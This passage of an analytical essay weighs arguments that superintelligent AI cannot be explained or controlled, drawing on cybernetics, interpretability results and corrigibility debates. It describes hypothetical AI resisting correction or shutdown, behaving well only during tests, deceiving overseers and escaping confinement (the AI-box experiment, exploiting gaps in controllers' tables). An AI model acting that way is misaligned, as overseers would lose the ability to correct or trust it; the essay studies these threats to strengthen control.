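The theorem is correct, but it rules out an extraordinary kind of understanding, in which a person has formal proofs about what S does on infinitely many questions. Someone without these proofs could still explain a particular answer, for example by saying that S judged a loop to be finite because its counter falls by 1 each time. Charlesworth states that, taken alone, the theorem appears to limit only an agent's ability to understand itself by deduction. To extend it to understanding in general, he needs the thesis that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He bases this thesis on a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth and takes no position on whether the thesis is true.

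Yampolskiy infers that a system which doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. But people who know nothing about their own neurons can correctly explain that they took an umbrella because it was raining.

### Certainty without understanding

People often don't need an explanation of how an answer was found, because they can check it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but if a machine offers 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. This conjecture, that P differs from NP, is still unproved.

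A proof can be far too long for anyone to take in, as Yampolskiy predicts, and still leave no reasonable doubt that the result is true. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Nobody has to read it, because Lean has a small core program that checks each step, and people can inspect that program. They still have to read the statement of the theorem to make sure it is the one they care about.

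Philosophers of science had been arguing for years about a similar situation in computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if that person, given their nature, could never know them all. No human could follow every step of a climate simulation, so if every step matters, the simulation is essentially opaque to humans.

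Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied in 2018 that people can still be justified in trusting such a simulation if it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can include tests of the software, comparisons of its results with measurements, checks on whether those results hold under small changes in the assumptions, and its past successes and failures. This is a sensible account of weather forecasts, because forecasting software doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. It is less reassuring about a machine that might behave well until it had a reason not to, because its record would then be poor evidence of its future behavior.

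A proof checker doesn't rely on the machine's record, but it needs a precise statement to check. Suppose a city asks a superintelligence to improve its hospitals, with a target of treating every patient within four hours of arrival. The machine could correctly prove that its plan met the target, even if the plan worked by keeping patients in ambulances outside so that they hadn't officially arrived. The error would be in the target. Brcic and Yampolskiy list two relevant ideas, which they mark as unproven. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The anticodifiability thesis is that no written set of universal moral rules would match our moral intuitions in all circumstances.

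Checking works well for a theorem, a chip design or a chemical with a specified structure, but it doesn't tell people whether a plan for their society is good. For that, they need to understand the plan well enough to judge it, and to know whether the machine has left out anything they would object to.

### What researchers can see inside a network

Yampolskiy wrote in 2019 that neural networks were black boxes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how networks compute their results, have made a good deal of progress since then, though they disagree about how much.

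A neural network consists largely of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number. Researchers had found neurons that responded to unrelated things. A famous one in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, and that this made it impossible to understand a network without first training a second model to separate the concepts.

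In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped describe some of the original examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these outputs have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

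Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Some researchers quoted in the same news report are much more sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of what happens inside the best models that researchers understand at under 0.01%.

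These views are less opposed than they look. Knowing what every neuron responds to is a great help, but a network's behavior depends on how its neurons combine, and a large network combines huge numbers of them at once. However, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that only a few neurons matter at a time. In one model, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts that were active and switched off the rest, and a measure of the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

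inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by a pseudonymous author, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more. If the trend continues, a complete account of a single step will keep getting longer even if every neuron in it is easy to describe.

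Anthropic has reached conclusions close to Cammarata's. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, summarise an earlier post's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, then test whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous hacking knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

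None of this explains a decision with 100% accuracy. An account that leaves out most of a network's neurons and slightly worsens its predictions is an approximation, as Yampolskiy would expect. But in the audits, an approximate picture of the model's neurons was enough to help auditors determine whether it contained a certain hidden behaviour.

### Does control need explanations?

Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how the drugs cause unconsciousness. They monitor the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and reduce the dose if something goes wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes AI oversight in a similar way. It defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.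 That evidence can include an explanation, but doesn't have to.

Developers often oversee an AI by having another AI read its actions and its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. People still need this oversight because no developer can yet promise that an AI agent will do only what it should. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points to recent failures, including one that happened while AISI was running tests. The weakening is a trend in the models companies now build, which could speed up or reverse, and it doesn't follow from any limit on explanation.

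Unlike an anaesthetic, a superintelligence might try to mislead the people who use it. Yampolskiy warns that if people get used to accepting a machine's answers without explanations, they won't notice when it starts to give wrong or manipulative ones. That is a good reason to want explanations, mainly of whether the machine is trying to deceive them. If people knew that it wasn't, they could leave most of its chemistry or engineering unexplained. Neither the counting argument nor Charlesworth's theorem shows that people couldn't understand the answer to whether a machine is deceiving them. But nobody yet has a reliable way to find that answer for today's models, let alone for a superintelligence.

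People could also refuse to act on any recommendation that they couldn't understand or check. Yampolskiy considers a machine that restricts itself to explainable decisions and objects that it would no longer make the best ones, which could itself be dangerous. He is right that there would be a downside, since a hospital with this rule would turn down a treatment that no doctor could understand, and some patients might die as a result.

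## Must a controller be as intelligent or as complex as what it controls?

People who can't predict a machine or follow its reasoning might still be able to limit what it does. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that with a superintelligence they could not. The argument has ten steps, which shorten to five:

1. A superintelligence is "essentially more intelligent than all humans".
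2. If humans solve the control problem, at least one human can limit what a superintelligence can do.
3. Anything that can limit a superintelligence has "a greater than or equal intelligence".
4. So if humans solve the control problem, at least one human is as intelligent as a superintelligence, which contradicts line 1.
5. So humans can't solve the control problem.

The argument is valid. Like Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence, it starts from a definition, and Rudnick thinks one could check it without investigating any actual machine.

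### Smarter by definition

Rudnick means line 1 in a strong sense. A property is essential to a thing if the thing has it in every possible world. On the usual view, for example, Socrates could not have existed without being human. Rudnick concludes that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. Control would then be impossible in the way a square circle is, not just too hard for engineers.

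The definition doesn't show that any particular machine had to be superintelligent. Bachelors are unmarried by definition, but any particular bachelor could have married. Similarly, a superintelligence is by definition smarter than all humans, but the same machine could have been no smarter than a child if it had had slower chips or less training. Rudnick himself discusses machines that start below human level and improve themselves, so they exist for a while without being superintelligent.

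Rudnick's argument still holds despite this objection, because it only requires the machine to be smarter than everyone while someone is controlling it. But the objection shows that the definition of superintelligence matters little to whether people can control a dangerous machine. If its makers slowed it down until it was less intelligent than they were, they would have it under control. Rudnick could still say that nobody had controlled a superintelligence, because the machine would no longer be one.

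Line 2 also has a gap, because it moves from humans in general to a single human. A thousand engineers with good computers can do things that none of them could do alone, and these might include controlling a superintelligent AI.

### The fungus and the ant

The argument depends mostly on line 3, which looks false. Walls limit people without being intelligent. The speed of light limits everything, and Rudnick mentions that it would stop a superintelligence on Earth from affecting distant parts of the universe. He evidently means line 3 to cover only agents that are trying to control the machine, but agents can use walls. A guard can hold a prisoner much cleverer than himself by locking the cell, because the lock does most of the restraining.

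Rudnick agrees that the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* controls ants despite being less intelligent than they are. The fungus infects an ant and makes it climb and bite down on a leaf, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, so it seems to move the ant directly, without changing what the ant wants.

He answers that line 3 is only about superintelligences. The fungus would refute a general rule that nothing can limit a more intelligent agent, and he gives up that rule as far too strong. The counterexample then no longer applies to line 3, but line 3 loses its main support, since the general rule, if true, would be a reason to believe it. Without the rule, line 3 is just the claim that nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit one. Humans are less intelligent than a superintelligence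 by definition, so this claim already includes the conclusion.

Rudnick sees that the restriction needs a defence. He says the answer is unknown, but suggests there may be a threshold of intelligence above which only an equal can impose limits, much as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power. He offers two pieces of evidence.

The first is Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which he played a confined AI and another person played its gatekeeper, communicating only by text. The gatekeeper would win $10 by keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky persuaded the first two gatekeepers to let him out. Rudnick reasons that a superintelligence might do the same. That is a good reason not to rely on a gatekeeper who can be persuaded, but line 3 requires a much stronger claim than "might". Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes and lost two.

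The second is an analogy with AlphaZero. Nobody can beat it in a fair game of chess, and Rudnick thinks controlling a superintelligence would be a similar contest played across the whole world. He accepts that a person might beat AlphaZero by taking days over each move or by using a stronger computer, but calls these cheats. In the larger contest, the only rules are the laws of physics, so he expects the more intelligent side to win.

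But the laws of physics don't forbid people to take their time or use computers, so neither would be cheating, and they don't guarantee the two sides equal positions. Suppose AlphaZero has only its king left, and its opponent has a king and a queen. From almost any such position, a casual player who has learned the standard method will force checkmate, and AlphaZero's skill makes no difference because it has no good moves left. The makers of a machine choose its starting position, though they could choose badly or give the machine so much to do that it had plenty of good moves.

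If line 3 is meant to state a logical impossibility, one conceivable counterexample refutes it. A superintelligence could run on a computer with no network, no screen and no other way to affect anything outside, and a person could switch it off after a minute. Such a machine would be useless, but the scenario involves no contradiction. Line 3 is therefore not a necessary truth, although something like it might be true of the machines that people would want to build.

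### Control that lasts

Rudnick considers two objections of his own. One is that people could give a machine its goals while it was still no smarter than they were. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have argued that Gandhi would not press a button that made him want to kill, because he didn't want people to die. A machine would likewise have a reason to keep its goals as it improved itself. The other is that a superintelligence might agree to a limit. For example, a human mind running on a very fast computer could agree not to harm people and keep its word.

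In both cases, something less intelligent would have limited a superintelligence, so Rudnick narrows his claim to *significant* control. He counts a limit as significant only if it would not have existed without human intervention and lasts as long as the machine. The first condition sensibly excludes the speed of light. The second is supposed to exclude early goals and consent, because either might not last. Brain damage could have changed Gandhi's values, a cosmic ray could change a bit in a machine's memory, and a machine that had consented could change its mind.

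All of these things could happen, but they don't have to. If a limit only has to last in fact, without a guarantee that it will, then it is possible that no cosmic ray hits the wrong bit and the machine keeps its goal until the end. That possibility is enough to refute the claim that such a limit must fail.

Rudnick often writes as though people must also *know* that the limit will last. This requirement makes his conclusion easier to defend, but reduces it to the claim that nobody can guarantee control. It also makes line 3 irrelevant. He leaves open that a "super-superintelligence" could control an ordinary superintelligence, but cosmic rays could also hit the controller's memory, so by this standard even a more intelligent controller would not have significant control.

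A stronger argument concerns goals. Yudkowsky wrote that in a machine able to rewrite all of itself, human-written code is only information about what people think the code should be. If so, a rule will last only as long as the machine has some reason to keep it. Anyone relying on the machine's goals to control it must get them right before it can resist correction. This makes it risky to rely on early instructions, but it doesn't show that the people giving them must be as intelligent as the finished machine.

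### Ashby's thermostat

An older theory offers more precise support for the idea that a controller has to match what it controls. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby used a countable quantity, *variety*, in place of intelligence. The variety of a set is the number of different things in it, or the logarithm of that number.

Ashby describes a game between D, the source of disturbances, and R, the regulator. D chooses a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. R's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Suppose the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. Each outcome can then appear in at most *c* rows, once per column, so R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. This result, which Ashby summed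 up as "variety can destroy variety", is the law of requisite variety.

For example, suppose that the temperature outside a house can be any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7°C, each equally likely. With the heater off, the living room is always 14 degrees warmer than outside, so it can be anywhere from 14 to 21°C. A heater that can only be off or add 4 degrees should be on when it is below 4°C outside. That keeps the room between 18 and 21°C, and no other on-off rule can reduce the number of room temperatures below four. More settings allow finer control:

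| Heater settings | Fewest room temperatures | Least uncertainty about the room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

The last column uses entropy, which measures uncertainty. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Write H(D) for the entropy of the disturbance, H(R) for that of the regulator's action, H(E) for that of the outcome, and H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the disturbance. Ashby's general result is

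H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The proof starts with the joint uncertainty about D and R, which equals both H(D) + H(R|D) and H(R) + H(D|R). For any fixed heater setting, different weather gives a different room temperature, so H(E|R) is at least H(D|R). Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is at most H(R) + H(E). Subtracting H(R) gives the inequality. If the regulator always responds in the same way to the same disturbance, H(R|D) is 0. For the on-off heater, H(E) is then at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

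How much variety the heater needs depends on which room temperatures people will accept. Two settings are enough if any temperature from 18 to 21°C will do, but the heater needs eight if the room must always be exactly 21°C.

It also depends on how much of the disturbance gets through. Ashby extends the law to tables in which each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). If better walls let the eight outdoor temperatures produce only four indoor ones, each from two outdoor temperatures, an on-off heater might hold the room to two temperatures. The walls do part of the regulating without responding to anything. Ashby compares a tortoise, whose shell protects it from many kinds of blows, with an unarmoured fencer, who has to see each thrust coming.

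People often state the law without these qualifications. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, the regulator's variety must be "equal to or greater than the variety in the system being regulated". Under that version, an off switch could not work. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states and its switch has two, but pressing the switch stops the computer whatever state it is in.

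The law does rule out one kind of control, in which people supervise every detail. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. He receives 576,000 bits a day, but the enemy's manoeuvres can vary by ten million, so he can't respond to them all. People who tried to approve everything a superintelligence did would have the same problem. But if the general only has to hold one bridge, he can ignore the manoeuvres that don't affect it, which is most of them.

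### Good regulators and models

A second theorem seems to require more of the controller. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) appears to prove that nobody can regulate a system without a model of it. If so, a superintelligence that nobody could model would be impossible to control.

The theorem is much narrower. Conant and Ashby assume that the system's events and the regulator's actions together determine an outcome, and that the events' probabilities are fixed or change only slowly. They count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Their theorem is that the *simplest* optimal regulator responds to each event with one definite action.

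This is because all the actions an optimal regulator uses for a given event must lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, the regulator could favour whichever outcome was already more common overall. That would make the outcomes more predictable and lower their entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal. A simpler regulator could therefore use just one of those actions for each event.

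Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this rule that assigns an action to each event. The on-off heater's rule is "on below 4°C, otherwise off", which contains no account of the weather. Even a regulator that always does the same thing has a model in this sense, if that action is the best response to every event. The theorem implies that the simplest optimal regulator never needs more different actions than there are events to respond to, and it does not show that a regulator must be as complex as the system.

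Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but call them "unnecessarily complex". The researcher John Wentworth, quoted in the LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, wrote that their paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a mathematics paper. He thinks the claim that a good regulator must be a model is false if making a model means working out a system's structure from information about it.

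Low entropy isn't the same as a good result, either. A room that is always at 60°C has an entropy of zero.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the original idea in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, but prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment. The theorem is more general than the original, but the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation and needn't amount to a detailed understanding of the system.

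### What a bit of information buys

Controllers usually do better if they can observe what they control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), put a limit on how much better. Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts, and C the controller's choice of action. Their bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_closed is the amount by which the controller reduces the system's entropy when it can observe the state first, and ΔH_open is the most that any of its actions could reduce it without that observation. I(X; C) is the information, in bits, that the controller's choice carries about the state. So each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy. Ashby's inequality has a similar form, because H(R) − H(R|D) is the information that the regulator's actions carry about the disturbance.

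Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and we want it off. We can only press a button that reverses it. If we can't see the lamp, pressing the button leaves us as uncertain as before. If we can see it, we gain 1 bit of information and can always get the lamp off. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, we gain about 0.53 bits, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

If we replace the button with a switch that turns the lamp off whether it was on or not, we no longer need to look. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes the same point about actions that send many states to one, which can reduce entropy without any information. Shutting down a computer or wiping its memory is such an action, however large the memory. But steering a computer through a complicated task may take a lot of information.

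Touchette and Lloyd also point out that reducing a system's entropy is necessary but not sufficient for control. Their bound concerns how well someone can narrow down the system's final state. It does not include intelligence as a variable, so a waterfall might be harder to regulate than a chess program.

### An opponent that looks for gaps

A defender of Rudnick could reply that thermostats are the wrong comparison, because a superintelligence trying to escape would choose its actions to exploit whatever its controllers had missed, which cold weather doesn't do.

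Suppose a lock opens for only one of a thousand possible keys. It never changes, so it has no variety of its own, but 999 of the keys lead to the same outcome, a shut door. Someone who tries one key at random has a one in a thousand chance of getting in. A thief who can try a new key every ten seconds will get in within three hours, and one who has seen the owner's key can copy it and get in at once. The lock is the same in all three cases, but it protects the house much less well against someone who looks for its weakness.

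Ashby's game also favours the regulator, who sees each move before replying and can consult the whole table. An intelligent opponent can feint, so that the controller learns less from a move than it seems to. It may also act before the controller can respond. Worst of all, it may find moves that are not in anyone's table. Yudkowsky, for example, imagined a noughts-and-crosses machine that used its own transistors as a radio.

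This reply is strong, and it explains why line 3 of Rudnick's argument is tempting. A more intelligent machine is likely to find more of its controllers' mistakes, but that only helps it if there are mistakes to find. In chess, the player with the extra queen has an answer to every move a lone king can make, so a better opponent gains nothing. Nobody has a complete table of answers for a machine that advises governments or runs laboratories.

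People can do much of the work of control before the machine exists to oppose them. Ashby treated design as a form of selection. Selecting one design out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and if a thousand of them would be safe, narrowing the choice to those thousand takes about 10. Neither number depends on how intelligent the finished machine will be. The difficulty is identifying the safe designs, since tests may not reveal them, especially if some of the machines would behave well only during the tests.

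The control theorist Edwin Chong, whom Yampolskiy quotes, described the AI control problem as "one of controlling controllers", and thought it not so different in principle from textbook problems. A superintelligence with a goal would itself be a regulator, and people's attempts to stop it would be disturbances it had to counter, so Ashby's law limits the machine as well. If people can cut its power in ten ways and it can counter only six of them, it can't be sure of staying on, however intelligent it is. It might find the other four counters, or persuade people to leave the power alone. Its chances of doing either depend partly on what it can reach and whom it can talk to, which its makers decide, at least at first.

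## Does every type of control give up either safety or control?

However well people design a superintelligence, they have to decide how it should treat their orders. Yampolskiy argues in the 2022 paper that no decision is satisfactory, because "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." If people stay in charge, their mistakes and malice will make the machine unsafe, but they lose control if the machine takes charge.

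He names four types of control and illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Takes the order almost literally |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder | Follows the order with some common sense |
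| Aligned | Pulls in at the next rest stop | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for an order | Judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Yampolskiy claims to prove that none of the four types of control can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. He uses a paradox against explicit control and an argument about human values against delegated control, and he treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between those two.

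### An order to disobey

The paradox is the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it hasn't followed the order either. Yampolskiy concludes that the machine is uncontrolled whatever it does. He compares the order to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

The order "disobey" isn't contradictory as it stands, because it doesn't specify what the machine should disobey. The longer versions in Yampolskiy's footnote, "disobey me" and "disobey my orders", are foolish, but a car can carry them out. If the passenger has already told the car to stay below 100 km/h, it can follow the order "disobey my orders" by driving at 110. If the passenger meant future orders, the car can turn right the next time it hears "turn left".

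The order produces a contradiction only if it refers to itself, as in "Disobey this order". The machine obeys this order if and only if it disobeys it, so nothing the machine does could count as obeying it.

Yampolskiy says that "Disobey!" differs from "draw a four-sided triangle", which is also impossible to carry out, because only "Disobey!" forces a machine to disobey by obeying. The two orders do differ logically. A machine that draws nothing has simply failed to draw the triangle, whereas a machine that ignores O seems to have disobeyed, as O required, and so seems to have obeyed, and so on without end.

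The contradiction arises only if every failure to carry out an order is disobedience, and we don't normally use the word that way. A soldier who can't salute because his arm is broken isn't disobeying the officer who told him to. Disobeying means refusing to do something you could have done. Nobody could carry out O, so a machine that ignores it neither obeys nor disobeys, and there is no contradiction. The difference between the two orders therefore doesn't matter for control. In both cases the machine should report that it can't do what the person asked and wait for another order.

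Ordinary software already does something similar. If you enter the formula =A1+1 in cell A1 of a spreadsheet, no number will satisfy it. The program warns you about a circular reference, but you still have control of the spreadsheet.

If explicit control requires a machine to carry out every order without exception, as Yampolskiy could insist, then no machine is under explicit control. Even a thermostat can't keep a room above 22°C and below 18°C at the same time. This limit has nothing to do with intelligence, and he wouldn't need a paradox to show it.

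In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy limit the proof to "degenerate conditions", which are paradoxical orders like O. They add that the proof covers only explicit control and applies equally to humans, and they leave the other three types of control to further research.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses the order "Disobey this order" to argue that absolute containment is theoretically impossible. That doesn't follow, because containment doesn't require obedience. A machine in a sealed box is still contained even if it can't carry out a paradoxical order.

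The example of the car on the motorway is a much better objection to explicit control, because the car does exactly what the passenger said and may get the passenger killed. Yampolskiy adds that human language is ambiguous and that people give conflicting orders. He rightly concludes that precise obedience isn't a desirable kind of control, and he doesn't need the paradox to support that conclusion.

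### Would better values replace us?

In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy mainly criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wished we were.

Yampolskiy calls present humanity H0 and the humanity that would result from this process H10000000. He argues that H0 would find the values of H10000000 unacceptable, so the machine would have to force those values on people or replace those people with others who already held them. He writes that the replacements might be smarter and better looking, but "they would not be us".

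This argument confuses what an improved version of you would want for itself with what it would want for you. Suppose you are about to visit Lisbon, and a machine works out what you would choose if you spoke perfect Portuguese. That version of you might buy itself a ticket to a play in Portuguese, but it would know that you don't speak the language, so it might advise you to buy a phrasebook. A machine can follow H10000000's advice about how to treat H0 without turning anyone into H10000000.

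Yudkowsky's proposal also includes conditions that Yampolskiy quotes elsewhere in the paper but leaves out of this argument. The machine should act where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and should extrapolate them as we would wish. If people don't want a machine to replace them, these conditions count against a method that ends in their replacement. But nobody knows how to extrapolate wishes this way, or whether different people's wishes would agree on much.

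Yampolskiy also argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, or it would be of little use. But an adviser can share our values and still be useful because it has better information. A doctor wants her patient to recover, just as the patient does, and can help because she knows more about medicine.

His most disturbing point is that improved humans might come to value something terrible. He thinks they would probably accept antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and so let humanity die out. He also cites a scenario by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in which a superintelligence aims to minimise suffering. The superintelligence notes that nobody suffers from not existing, and that people can't accept this because evolution has biased them towards existence. It decides that non-existence would be best for all future conscious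 beings on Earth, and acts on this out of benevolence.

Yampolskiy gives no reason to think that antinatalism is a likely result. But if people trust a machine because it reasons about values better than they do, they might not be able to tell a moral discovery from a disastrous mistake, so they would want to be able to change their minds. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the programmers must eventually make the last decision and set the AI "irrevocably in motion". Yampolskiy replies that people should always be able to undo such a decision.

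### Can people delegate and stay in control?

Whether delegation gives up control depends on how control is defined. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that A controls B if A can influence B to achieve the states of the world that A desires. By this definition, makers who gave a machine the right goals would control it even if they never gave it another order, much as a gunner controls where a shell lands by aiming the gun. But just as the gunner can't call the shell back, the makers might be unable to stop the machine later.

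The 2022 paper has a stricter requirement, that people have "the final say in what the system does or doesn't do". This still allows a great deal of delegation. A passenger on the way to the gym has the final say if the car turns round when told to. A company's board has the final say if it can dismiss the chief executive, even if it meets only four times a year and knows far less about the business.

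Yampolskiy overlooks this possibility when he considers a fifth type of control, in which a human and an AI merge into a cyborg. He predicts that the human brain will become a bottleneck and drop out, because it is slow and has nothing to offer. The brain would be too slow to make most of the decisions, but the human could still hold a veto.

A veto is worthless if the machine can ignore it. *Corrigibility* is the property of accepting correction and shutdown, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls it paradoxical, since a corrigible superintelligence would accept constraints it could overcome. The paper considers several ways of making a superintelligence corrigible:

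- **It values accepting correction.** The paper objects that this restates the alignment problem instead of solving it.
- **Its construction makes resistance impossible, however clever it is.** Nobody has shown how to build such a machine.
- **It is too weak to resist.** This contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence.
- **It decides for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.** The paper leaves this possibility open, but isn't sure that it differs from the machine valuing correction.

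These objections show that nobody yet knows how to achieve revocable authority, not that it is impossible. A machine that decided for itself to accept correction would be the least reassuring, because it might later decide otherwise. The claim that a superintelligence could always resist also goes too far, since one on a completely isolated computer might be unable to.

People could also keep a veto that is too dangerous to use. Yampolskiy quotes the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, who warned in his manifesto that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". This could happen without any machine seizing power. A country that let a superintelligence run its power grid, hospitals and food supply could lose the ability to run them itself, and its government would then have a veto only in name.

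The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a kind machine wouldn't solve this problem. He draws on Philip Pettit's theory that people are unfree if someone else can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never does. People under a kind superintelligence would therefore be like the pets of a kind owner. People subject to power are free only if they can contest it and, in the end, overthrow whoever holds it. Sparrow thinks people couldn't do this to a superintelligence, so he concludes that we have strong reason to stop research that might produce one.

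In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also show that we shouldn't want God to exist, since God could interfere in our choices and we couldn't overthrow him. Anyone who would welcome God's existence must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Sparrow also doubts that a machine unable to want certain things could be a genuine agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents.

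Some readers will accept the conclusion about God. For others, Luck's reply suggests that losing control to a perfectly good ruler might be acceptable, but not that they would keep control. That makes the analogy less useful for a superintelligence, which, unlike God, isn't good by definition. People who give up the ability to overthrow it lose their remedy if they have misjudged it. Sparrow's argument applies only to a superintelligence that people can't overrule. He takes that assumption from the literature on superintelligence and calls it "an article of faith" there.

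### Responding to reasons

Yampolskiy's examples suggest that control decreases step by step from the literal car to the one that goes to the gym. The order is different under a theory from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments had demanded that such weapons remain under "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

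One requirement, which they call tracking, is that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. One of their examples of a system that fails this requirement is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

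The other condition, tracing, requires that whatever the system does can be traced back to at least one human involved in its design or use. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is still responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who didn't check an aircraft's automatic systems before take-off may be responsible for what those systems do later.

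Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a human who merely presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't have meaningful control. In their view, meaningful control doesn't require constant human involvement, and people can and should combine greater machine autonomy with human control.

The tracking condition implies that the car that stops in the middle of the motorway is under less human control than the one that pulls onto the hard shoulder. The passenger had a reason to stop but also a reason not to be hit by a lorry, and the literal car responds only to the words of the command. So the change from explicit to implicit control improves both safety and control. To judge the car at the gym, we would need to know whether it would have driven on if the passenger had sprained an ankle or had a job interview. If so, it responds to the passenger's reasons much better than if it would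 have stopped anyway.

The theory is a limited guide to superintelligence because it requires a system's responsiveness to human reasons to be demonstrable, and nobody can yet demonstrate this for a superintelligence in situations it hasn't met. It also doesn't settle whose reasons matter. A system can meet the tracking condition by following the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even when these conflict with the user's, so a car could be under meaningful human control while its passenger is powerless. A system can also meet the condition while pursuing bad goals.

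People can give a machine authority without giving it the final say, as they do with collision-avoidance systems in aircraft. Pilots normally defer to these systems in split-second emergencies, because the systems react faster and can coordinate with the other aircraft. But a pilot can override the system, for example if the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs.

### From the extremes to the middle

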